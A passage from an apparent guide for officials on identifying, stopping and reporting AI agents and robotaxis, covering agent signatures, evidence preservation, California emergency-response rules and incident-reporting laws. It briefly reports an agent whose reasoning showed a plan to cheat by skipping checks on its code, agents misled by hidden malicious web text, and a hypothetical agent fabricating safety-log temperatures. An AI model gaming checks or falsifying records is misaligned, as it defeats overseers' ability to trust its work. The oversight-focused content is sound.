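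The scheme covers only web traffic, and only companies that choose to take part. A licensing office would learn nothing from it about an artificial voice on the telephone. Meunier and Major also warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most web requests don't have one. An office that rejected every unsigned application would turn away nearly everyone who fills in the form themselves.

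Signatures protect privacy better than a number plate does. The draft advises against keys that identify individual people, and a valid signature doesn't show who asked the agent to act. That protects a motorist who doesn't want every website to know about an unpaid fine. But an official who wants to penalise the operator would have to ask the company which customer was responsible.

Forging a signature without the secret key should be practically impossible, but someone may be able to reuse an old one. In its simplest form, the signature covers the website's address but not the contents of the request, so anyone who intercepts a signed request could attach its signature to different contents and send them to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Companies can choose to sign the contents too, and a public office that wants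 a signature to prove what an application contained should require this. The draft also provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately, so websites may keep accepting it until they next update their copies of the keys.

Unlike a signature, a search of a host's logs can trace an agent to a customer's account even if the agent's operator never agreed to identify itself. But the search works only after something has gone wrong, and it may produce false matches. Investigators could also combine the two methods, using a signature to determine which company to approach first so that they would not have to send their signal to every host.

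American government work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a discussion paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its questions are basic ones, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last or change with each task, and how to withdraw a key. NIST has since said that many of the difficulties have troubled identity systems for decades.

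The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. In November 2026 the centre's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and described the project as only potential. The work is mainly about agents inside organisations, so it may help an agency trace its own agents well before it helps a clerk trace a stranger's.

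### What an official should preserve

Ezell and colleagues list the information investigators need to explain an agent's behaviour: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. The operator or the developer holds almost all of this. An official can help by keeping whatever will lead investigators to the right log, and anything the companies cannot see themselves.

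- The time of each event, as precisely as possible and with the time zone. A log search needs a narrow period, and the date may identify the software version.
- The place. For a machine this is the exact location and direction of travel. For a software agent it is the web page, email address or telephone line that it used.
- Every identifier, copied exactly, including number plates, robot and drone numbers, account names, telephone numbers, network addresses and digital signatures. An account name is only a lead, because agents can use other people's credentials.
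- All messages in their original electronic form, including the office's own. A retyped message may lose the string of characters that a host needs to search for, and the office's replies are what the agent read.
- A copy of the web page or instructions that the agent was following. Ezell and colleagues point out that agents can go wrong because a page is unclear or contains hidden malicious text, and the page may have changed by the next day.

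The official should also ask the companies to keep their logs. An official seldom knows how long a company keeps its records, so it is safest to send the request the same day. Chocron and colleagues assume that hosts store logs for a limited time, and their method for finding subtler signals relies on data that a host would keep only briefly. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the agents' stored files instead of preserving them, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have taken much longer to connect their investigations.

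Officials can ask a company to keep records before anyone has established whether there was a violation, and the company doesn't have to hand over anything private to comply. The request should give the time and the identifiers, and ask the company to keep the software version, the instructions the agent received, a record of the tools it used and any written reasoning. The reasoning can be especially revealing. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which the reasoning of one of OpenAI's agents showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its own code.

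If the official doesn't know which company hosts the model, the operator is the best person to ask, unless the operator is a suspect. A suspect who learns of the inquiry may delete the records or move the agent to another host, so the official should leave the request to investigators, who can approach the host confidentially.

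## Responding on the spot

The purpose of an on-the-spot response is to limit the harm an agent is doing. An official may have only minutes to do this, while tracing the agent can take days. For example, an officer who gets a stalled robotaxi out of an ambulance's way has responded well even if nobody learns why the car stalled. Punishing the company responsible, or getting it to correct its software, comes later and is usually someone else's job.

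An official responding on the spot doesn't have to settle most of the questions that make violations hard to judge. A driverless car blocking a fire engine has to move whether it malfunctioned, did what its developer intended or was waiting there lawfully.

### Five degrees of force

The mildest response is to observe. If a delivery robot hesitates at a kerb with plenty of room around it, an officer can note the time and watch for a minute, because the robot may well start moving again without help. The officer can also contact the operator and ask what the robot is doing. A firmer response is to instruct the agent, by using the hand signals an officer would give a human driver or by telling a remote worker where it should go. If that fails, the officer can stop or move the agent. The most forceful response is to exclude agents from a whole area, which also affects those that are behaving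 properly.

Officials should generally choose the mildest response that will work in time, but they needn't try milder ones first. An officer who sees a robotaxi rolling towards a firefighter's hose should stop it before asking anyone why it is there.

Excluding agents can harm people who rely on them, which is easy to overlook. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who accepts that keeping driverless cars away from major events could help in the short term. But he points out that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital.

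Companies sometimes withdraw their own self-driving cars. Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before storms in November 2026, after its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Regulators can also order cars off certain roads, as California's DMV did that month when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

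### California's rules since July 2026

After San Francisco's public safety officials complained about driverless cars, California's legislature passed emergency response rules for the cars in 2024, which took effect on 1 July 2026. In August 2023, driverless cars run by Cruise had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions.

The statute, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), requires a company to run a free emergency telephone line whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. A person who can see what the cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to such a person within 30 seconds. Police officers, dispatchers and other first responders can use these links.

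The remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether a company has to offer all three. This matters because an immobilised car can still block an ambulance.

Some cars have an override system that lets a person at the scene take control. The company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. The statute doesn't mention paramedics in this requirement, so an ambulance crew may have to rely on the remote worker. Large driverless trucks must have the telephone line but are exempt from the voice-device and override rules.

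An official can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area by sending an "emergency geofencing message". The message includes the area's address, junction or coordinates and how long the restriction should last. The official can extend the restriction if the emergency continues.

For these orders, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the company two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area, but sets no deadline for the vehicles to get out. A company could therefore meet the two-minute limit while its cars sat in a traffic jam for an hour. Reports often misstate this limit. AI Directory, for example, says that vehicles must leave within two minutes.

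The California DMV's own announcement sounds stricter. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside the area must exit, and that violations could lead to a company's permit being restricted or suspended. But in its statement of reasons, the DMV says it rewrote its definition of the area to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft required more than the legislature had.

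A city also has to arrange access to the system in advance. After an official notifies the company that they want to send these messages, it has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A city that gave notice on 1 July might not have had a working connection until mid-August.

### One stop, from approach to release

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped across the only open lane beside a crash, and an ambulance is waiting behind it. The first danger is that the car will start moving again while somebody is in front of it. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies must give first responders a plan that explains how to approach the car safely and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The officer approaches from the side, looks for passengers and checks the light or display in the cabin that shows whether the self-driving system is on.

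The officer then uses the voice device to give the number plate and explain that an ambulance is waiting. It is safest to ask the remote worker to immobilise the car before anyone steps in front of it, then agree on exactly where it should go. "Reverse ten metres and stop by the blue van" is much clearer than "Get it out of the way", which could send the car into another lane the ambulance needs.

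If the remote worker can't move the car, a trained officer may be able to drive it using the override. Otherwise the crew has to push it, tow it or take the ambulance round another way. The plan must also explain how to disconnect the car's electrical power. Cutting the power could be essential after a collision or fire, but in a blocked lane it might only make the car harder to move.

The stop ends when the officer tells the remote worker that the car can go, or that it must wait for the company to collect it. The statute requires an area order to have a duration but doesn't require one for a single immobilised car, so the officer and the worker should agree on who will restart it and when. The officer should also write down when the call began, when somebody answered and when the car moved. Companies certify their own compliance with the 30-second rule, and officers' notes would be one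 of the few independent checks on it.

### What went wrong in the blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

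SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet seems to have been smaller. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, or about 4% of the stops, and first responders removed at least two cars themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation.

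Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they could send the company a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that Waymo couldn't keep up, according to the company's account in Smart Cities Dive. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the same surge had delayed its answers to calls on the first responder line. The company apologised, but declined to say how many remote workers it had for each car or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

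The new rules would have made the 53-minute wait a clear breach. They would have done less about the cause, because a worker who answers in 30 seconds may still have hundreds of other cars waiting for help. Waymo's update to help its cars recognize large power cuts is more promising, since it should reduce the number of requests. The company also said it had given its hotline staff more training and started to sort problems by urgency. Without the staffing figures, the city can't judge whether these changes would be enough in another blackout.

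### Three days into the new rules

An early test came on 4 July 2026, after more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody reported any injuries. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars were in the show's only parking area and that the jam also trapped public shuttle buses.

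Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, manual overrides for public safety officials "did not work as designed" that night. His account is second-hand and doesn't show whether the equipment failed or the officials hadn't learned to use it. Even a perfect override probably wouldn't have helped with a car that had run out of power.

An order to clear the area might not have helped either, because the cars had nowhere to go once the streets were full. They needed to be kept out before the crowd arrived, but the statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which does not describe a Fourth of July fireworks show. The city has little authority over robotaxis, so it would have needed the company's agreement or action by the state. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that they can cope with large events, and to require a working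 override.

Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that driverless cars can travel in a line, and that if the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". An officer who frees one car at a time is badly equipped to deal with a whole line of stalled cars.

### The federal demand

The problem also occurred in Texas, where, by DeGeurin's account, robotaxis obstructed the response to a shooting in Austin. AI Directory reports that Austin officials discussed a recent incident in which a driverless vehicle blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and said that reaching Waymo's remote staff had sometimes taken longer. California's time limits don't apply in Texas, and even two minutes is a serious delay for a patient who isn't breathing.

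On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare cases.

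The demand had less force than some headlines suggested. The letter gave the end of July only as the date for meetings where the agency would hear the companies' solutions, although Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reported it as the deadline for a fix. The letter set no penalties, but in it the agency threatened to use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address serious safety problems. Carrier Management (2026) noted that the letter named no companies or incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the Austin shooting was among the incidents it referred to. In its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA said it had only begun to draft new safety guidance and performance standards for the cars.

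NHTSA asked the companies for solutions in meetings rather than in published replies, so it is hard to know what they promised. Waymo's public statements that summer were general. It told ABC7 San Francisco that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would work with officials on the lessons. When first responders complained earlier, Waymo said that it valued their feedback and had trained more than 35,000 of them.

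Congress may go further. On 28 July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders or driving through crime scenes (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would require companies to communicate better with first responders in emergencies such as power cuts (The Voice of San Francisco, 2026). Better communication would have shortened the 53-minute call, but it wouldn't improve a car's ability to recognise a flare.

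### Authority, training and mistakes

An officer can make things worse by intervening. A robotaxi that seems to have stalled may have stopped for a child the officer can't see, and ordering it forward would be dangerous. The remote worker may be able to see through the car's cameras, so the officer should give them a moment to object. Immobilising a car can also be a mistake, for example on a railway crossing.

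Impostors are another risk. Someone who convincingly impersonated a police officer could stop a car with a passenger inside, or empty a street of robotaxis. A company that has to answer in 30 seconds has little time to check who is calling, and people are poor at recognising artificial voices. Cities and companies could agree on passwords or call-back numbers when they set up the area-clearing system.

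California may also be unable to keep all of its rules. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules on the voice device and the cabin indicator govern vehicle design, which federal law may reserve for NHTSA. If a court agreed, officers could lose the voice link in the car. The telephone line requirement would probably be safer from this challenge, because it concerns how a company runs its service.

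California requires companies to offer override training but doesn't require officers to attend. Waymo's total of 35,000 trained responders doesn't show how many could move a car at night with an ambulance waiting. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute found gaps in first responders' knowledge and in policy, and developed guides to recognising and dealing with automated vehicles. Officers in cities with few robotaxis will forget most of a lecture before they need it, so a short card with the emergency number and the first three things to do would probably help them more.

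The SAFER SKIES Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, lets trained state and local law enforcement officers use approved equipment to take control of a drone or bring it down if it poses a credible threat, such as to a crowded event. Previously, only a few federal departments could legally do this. Because the power is meant for threats, it shouldn't cover a delivery drone that has merely strayed from its route. A falling drone can also injure people below, so it is better to look up the owner and telephone first if there is time.

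### Holding a filing at the counter

A clerk can usually stop a software agent's work from taking effect, even though they can rarely stop the agent itself. If an application arrives with a licence number that doesn't exist, for example, the clerk could respond in four steps.

1. Accept the application and record the date, then hold only the decision that depends on the doubtful part. The applicant shouldn't miss a deadline because of a question that may have an innocent answer.
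2. Ask for a responsible human, meaning someone who can confirm or correct the contents. The request should identify the problem ("we can't find this licence number") and not simply ask whether the applicant used AI, which usually breaks no rule.
3. Offer another route, such as a telephone call, a paper form or an appointment, in case the agent keeps making the same mistake.
4. Keep the original application and a note of what the clerk asked, what answer came back and how long the hold lasted.

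The first step depends on the official's legal authority. American federal court clerks, for example, may not refuse a filing solely because its form is wrong. They can enter a suspicious motion and alert a judge, but the judge must decide what to do with it. A benefits officer may have more power to delay a decision, and therefore more opportunity to hurt someone by mistake. If only about one suspicion in four is right, as in the earlier invented example, holding every suspicious claim would delay three honest people for each violation caught.

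If an agent sends an office hundreds of applications an hour, the office may need to limit how many it accepts from one account, or block the account. Either measure can affect people who have done nothing wrong. A legal aid charity, for example, might send all its clients' applications through one account, so a temporary limit and a telephone call would be a better start than a block.

If the agent belongs to the agency, a caseworker should be able to pause its work on a case and reach somebody who can switch it off entirely. The agency has to decide in advance who that person is and who will do the agent's work while it is off. Otherwise, switching off an agent that has wrongly closed ten claims could leave thousands of other people waiting for their money.

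### An applicant who relies on an agent

These steps can still go badly for someone who can't easily deal with the office without an agent. For example, a woman whose disability prevents her from speaking clearly or typing for long might use an agent to renew her housing benefit. She earns $14,400 a year, or $1,200 a month, but the agent enters $14,400 as her monthly income.

It would be better for the caseworker to continue the claimant's existing payments, hold only the new calculation and send a written message asking her to confirm her monthly income with a payslip. Suspending her benefit and telling her to telephone would punish her for the agent's mistake and offer a remedy she can't use. American disability law generally requires public bodies to make reasonable changes to their procedures for disabled people, so the caseworker should offer the other routes without requiring her to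 use them.

She may well answer through the same agent, so the caseworker can't be sure she read the question. This hardly matters for the income figure, because a payslip or payroll record can settle it. It matters more if the caseworker suspects she never authorised the claim. The office could then write to the address already on file, or arrange to meet her with a supporter she chooses. Either would check that she wants the benefit without making her prove she can apply unaided.

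A mistake on an emergency line would be far worse. If she fell and her agent called for an ambulance, the dispatcher would hear an artificial voice and might suspect a hoax. The dispatcher should ask for the address and send help as for any other caller, and leave questions about the voice for later.

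## Reporting what was seen

After an officer clears a stalled robotaxi from the road, others can learn from the incident only if the officer writes a field report and sends it to someone who can act on it. A field report punishes nobody by itself, unlike a citation such as a parking ticket, which starts a legal process and usually ends in a fine. An official can also write a field report about conduct that may have broken no rule.

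A member of the public can complain about the same incident, but has no duty to note the number plate or the exact time. The operator has the logs, so it can report the incident much more precisely, but it also has an interest in how the incident looks.

Operators also report only what the rules define as reportable. California's 2026 regulations require robotaxi companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Under the definition in the California State Assembly paper, the car must be in an active traffic lane and unable to continue, so that somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A robotaxi that blocked a lane for 20 minutes and then drove away by itself wouldn't count. During the blackout, San Francisco knew of manual retrievals in only about 4% of the stops, so Waymo might not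 have had to report most of the stops under this definition.

From July 2028, companies will have to track their response times and send the state quarterly reports, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Regulators will find those reports easier to trust if they can compare them with what officers wrote down at the time.

### The notice of noncompliance, step by step

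California's notice of noncompliance is a field report with its own form, OL 325. The start date is 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's memo to manufacturers, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Assembly paper incorrectly gives it as 1 January 2026 in its passage on the notices.

Only a peace officer can issue a notice. In California, peace officers include police officers, sheriffs' deputies and highway patrol officers, but generally not parking officers or ordinary firefighters, who also often deal with robotaxis. The statute, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows an officer to issue a notice "upon observing" an alleged violation, so a resident's video is probably not enough.

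Before the form existed, the San Francisco Police Department had a rougher version of this procedure. Its guidelines told officers to write an incident report if they saw an empty car commit a moving violation. The report was to include the company's name, the number plate, the car's own number or name, the person monitoring it, and a description of the violation.

The new form records much of the same information. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Template*, which companies use to pass notices on, has fields for the date and time, the car's details, anyone the officer dealt with, what happened to the car afterwards, and the officer's name and badge number. Companies must give the location as GPS coordinates to four decimal places, which is accurate to roughly ten metres. The officer describes the driving in free text. The form has no separate field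 for the law the car allegedly broke or for any harm it caused, so anyone who wants to count the notices about red lights or delayed ambulances will have to read them all.

After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The officer may also tell the remote worker that a notice is coming. If there was no stop, the officer sends the notice to the address in the company's plan for first responders.

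The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review. An officer can do this if the car's driving seemed to present a "clear or potential danger" to others. Both limits start when the company receives the notice, so delivery time can matter more than the limits themselves. Suppose an officer sees a robotaxi run a red light on a Friday night but can't stop it. The officer posts the notice on Monday and it arrives on Thursday. The company has until Sunday to send it on, nine days after the violation. Marking it as a priority would reduce that to seven days.

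It is also unclear whether a company "receives" a notice left in the car when the officer puts it there or when a worker finds it at the depot that night. Telling the remote worker about the notice would at least create a record that the company knew.

Once the DMV has the notice, it can ask for video from the start of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. This is perhaps the most useful part of the procedure, because an officer who writes a paragraph about a bad turn can give the regulator a reason to request evidence that officers could not collect themselves.

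### A report that travels through the accused

The main weakness is that the regulator learns about the violation from the company that allegedly committed it. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and the Assembly paper finds it unclear how they could contact the department to check that it arrived. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to forward a notice on time, but only if it knows the notice exists.

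Police departments could fix part of this themselves by keeping copies of the notices they issue. A department that had issued 50 could ask the DMV how many it had received. If the DMV had received only 46, someone could look for the other four.

The company also copies the officer's words into the DMV's template, which has only a yes-or-no field for whether the officer signed the original. An employee could shorten or soften the description, perhaps without meaning to. If the company attached a scan of the original form to each submission, the DMV could check the copy against it.

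The Assembly paper also criticises the bill for not specifying a penalty and says it is unclear what, if anything, the DMV will do about a notice. The legislature's analysis of the bill, quoted in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, had already acknowledged this gap.

Before the Assembly paper appeared, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in a Los Angeles Times story, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the department would review each incident, investigate if necessary and decide what the company had to fix. If the company couldn't correct the problem, or kept breaking the rules, the DMV could restrict or suspend its permit. This is a fair answer on penalties, since losing part of its service area could cost a company far more than a traffic fine. But Groveman did not mention how many notices would trigger action,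 and his answer doesn't address notices that never arrive.

San Francisco was more worried about whether officers would use the form at all. In comments to the DMV published by SFMTA, its transport agency, the city argued that issuing a notice should be as easy as citing a human driver for a moving violation, without extra burdens that would deter officers. Officers may also lack the form if their station has not ordered it. According to California DMV's *Law Enforcement Resources*, a police agency must request copies on its letterhead by mail, fax or email, and the DMV supplies them subject to availability.

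The city also objected when the DMV dropped a proposed requirement for a light or sign on the outside of the car to show that the self-driving system was on. According to SFMTA's later comments, the revised draft required an indicator only inside the cabin. The notices cover only violations that happen while the system is engaged, and an empty car isn't necessarily driving itself, because it could have a remote driver. An officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light and drive away can't check the indicator in the cabin.

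### How many notices?

Five months after the notices began, neither the DMV nor any large police force appears to have published a count. Maxwell, writing in November 2026, explains the notices in some detail and gives the exact number of parking tickets Waymo received in San Francisco, including 577 on one stretch of road near Pier 39, but has no figure for notices. A city can count the parking tickets it issues, but notices can come from hundreds of police agencies, and only the companies and the DMV are in a position to add them up.

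Even a published total would be hard to interpret. If the DMV had received only 20 notices, the cars might be driving well, or officers might be ignoring violations, lacking forms or sending notices that the companies never forwarded. The DMV could quickly check whether officers lack forms, because its supply office should know how many each police agency has ordered. An agency that patrols hundreds of robotaxis and has never ordered a form is probably not reporting anything.

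### The fire department's log

In 2023, San Francisco firefighters began reporting encounters with driverless cars on their department's general form for unusual occurrences, without needing a special one. In June, the Los Angeles Times reported that the department had logged at least 39 incidents since January. In one, a car drove through emergency tape into a street strewn with fallen electrical wires. In two others, cars blocked fire station driveways.

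By August, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, was publicly citing more than 50 incidents. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) also mentions the department's complaints about dozens of incidents that year.

The state's utilities regulator approved a large expansion of robotaxi service in August 2023 despite the log. But the log gave city officials firmer evidence than anecdotes for the complaints that led to the 2024 law. It is impossible to tell how much the log contributed to the law, because in autumn 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, which would have alarmed legislators anyway.

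Firefighters had a strong reason to write these reports because the cars were getting in the way of their work. This fits the earlier prediction that officials act fastest on obstructions, and it means the log can't show how often the cars ran red lights or drove too fast. The log also didn't give the total number of emergency calls. Thirty-nine incidents would be alarming in a few hundred calls, but much less so in many thousands.

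But the log had two advantages over the notice. Crews could record an obstruction without deciding whether it was a violation, and the city kept the reports, so the chief could count them and take the number to a public hearing. Oddly, the firefighters whose complaints helped create the notice generally can't issue one. If they stopped keeping their log because an official form now exists, the state would probably learn less about blocked fire engines than it did in 2023.

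### How often professionals report

Nobody has measured the share of AI agents' violations that officials report. In medicine, where researchers have measured reporting for decades, most adverse events go unreported even though staff are trained and know the forms.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of harmful reactions that health professionals had voluntarily reported with an estimate of how many had occurred, often from a more thorough search. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

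That range is more informative than the median. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. At 82% it stands for fewer than six, and at 98% for 50. So the DMV couldn't estimate robotaxi violations by multiplying its notices by a standard factor. Trends in notices would also be hard to interpret, because notices would double if officers began to report 12% of violations instead of 6%, even if the number of violations stayed the same.

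Professionals usually failed to report even serious reactions. In the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospital studies, it was about 95% for serious reactions.

The inspector general of the US health department found something similar in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors reviewed the records of a national sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and identified those harmed by their care. The inspector general's staff then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had recorded each case of harm, and found that they had recorded about 14%.

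This design is stronger than a survey of staff because the reviewers found the events independently of the reports. It also gave some idea of why reports were missing. Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't considered 62% of the events reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Most of the problem was therefore disagreement over what counts as reportable, which a faster form wouldn't solve.

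Aviation has a much better reputation for reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA pays for. NASA removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

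The system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year. Nobody knows how many events pilots don't report, so this total can't be turned into a reporting rate. NASA warns against using the numbers to estimate how common a problem is. Pilots also have an incentive to report that police officers lack, because reporting a mistake protects a pilot's licence, while an officer gains nothing by reporting a robotaxi.

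### Why people don't report, and what has helped

Effort is the most obvious cause, and the easiest for police forces to reduce. An officer can already write a traffic ticket in minutes. If a notice requires a paper form, a description, a look in the glove compartment and a letter to the company after the car has driven away, many officers will skip it and take the next call. An electronic form that filled in the car's details from its plate would help, as would sending copies to the company and the DMV at the same time.

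Fear of punishment matters most when people report their own mistakes. Denmark's air traffic controllers rarely reported incidents until a 2001 law made reporting compulsory but confidential and protected them from punishment if they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety group, says reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. The law changed several things at once, so protection from punishment can't account for the whole rise, but a rise this large is hard to explain without it.

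A patrol officer has little to fear from reporting someone else's car, but a caseworker who reports her own agency's agent is much more like the Danish controllers. She may have approved the agent's work without reading it, or her manager may have chosen the software. Agencies that want to hear about their agents' mistakes should promise not to discipline staff for honest errors they report promptly.

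Doubt about what counts as reportable was the main problem in the hospital study, and training can reduce it. *An Educational Intervention to Improve Physician Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Figueiras et al., 2006) describes a trial in northern Portugal that randomly assigned groups of doctors to receive visits addressing common misconceptions, such as the belief that a doctor must be certain a drug caused the reaction. These doctors then reported about ten times as many reactions as the comparison group. Reporting had been very low, so even the higher rate probably left many reactions unreported. Still, few other remedies have such good evidence. Police could receive similar training in a short session where officers watch video clips of robotaxis, decide which incidents they would report, and then compare answers.

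The last reason people don't report is that they hear nothing back when they do. Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australian hospitals. Lack of feedback was the most common barrier for both groups, named by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. People don't always give their real reason, though, and some may have blamed lack of feedback because it was easier than admitting they hadn't made the effort.

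Evans and colleagues later tested a remedy in 20 hospital units, giving ten of them training, simpler ways to report and better feedback. Reporting rose more in those ten units than in the others. The researchers didn't assign the units at random, and all the changes came together, so the result doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. Feedback would cost California almost nothing. The DMV could email the officer when it receives a notice and again when it closes the case. The first email would also confirm that the notice had arrived.

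### Where to report a software agent

No equivalent of the notice exists for software agents. Several laws and databases accept reports of AI incidents, but almost all rely on the companies to report them. Two invented cases illustrate how they would work for an official. In the first, a licensing clerk finds that an agent has filled in an application with a nonexistent licence number. In the second, a restaurant inspector discovers that a kitchen's agent has been making up the fridge temperatures in its safety log.

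The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms that count: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report most other cases.

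The dates are confusing because lawmakers changed some of them. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 or, for AI in certain regulated products, 2 August 2028. Companies therefore must report serious incidents before they have to meet many of the standards, such as keeping logs, that would help them explain what happened.

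Neither the clerk nor the inspector could file an Article 73 report, because that duty belongs to the provider. Their cases probably wouldn't qualify either. An agent that fills in forms may not be a high-risk system, and the false licence number has not yet harmed anyone. The invented temperatures might qualify if they led to a serious outbreak of food poisoning, but by then the inspector's warning would be too late to prevent it.

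A caseworker will have a better way to report an agent if it belongs to her own agency. The Act treats AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits as high-risk, and it requires organisations that use such systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Once that duty applies, in December 2027, the caseworker could report to her manager, and the agency would have to pass on any serious incident.

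Article 85 is more open. It lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act complain to the national authority, so an official could use it without special status. But the complaint must be about an infringement of the Act, and lying on a licence application isn't one. Article 85 would suit a call taker much better, because the Act requires developers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A benefits office that kept getting calls from an artificial voice claiming to be human would have specific grounds to complain.

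California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the models' developers and from the public, so the clerk could submit one. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

It would almost certainly be the wrong place for a clerk's report. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the definition covers stolen model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. A member of the public also has to explain why the incident qualifies. A clerk can't know whether a model deceived its developer, and a false licence number is far less serious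 than the harms the definition covers. New York's law uses the same definition, so its channel will have the same limits.

Public databases are the easiest places to report an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes alleged harms and near misses, so both the clerk and the inspector could use it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports, so it would probably miss a single odd licence application. Neither database can order a company to fix anything. Before publishing a report about a real applicant, an official would also have to remove personal details and might need a supervisor's permission.

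For now, the clerk's best option is probably to tell whoever already handles false applications and mention that an agent may have been involved. The inspector should cite the restaurant under ordinary food safety rules, which apply regardless of who or what invented the temperatures. Both responses deal with the case at hand, but the agent's developer wouldn't learn that its product fabricates records, and nobody would connect the incident with similar ones in other cities.

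### Forms that ask for the wrong things

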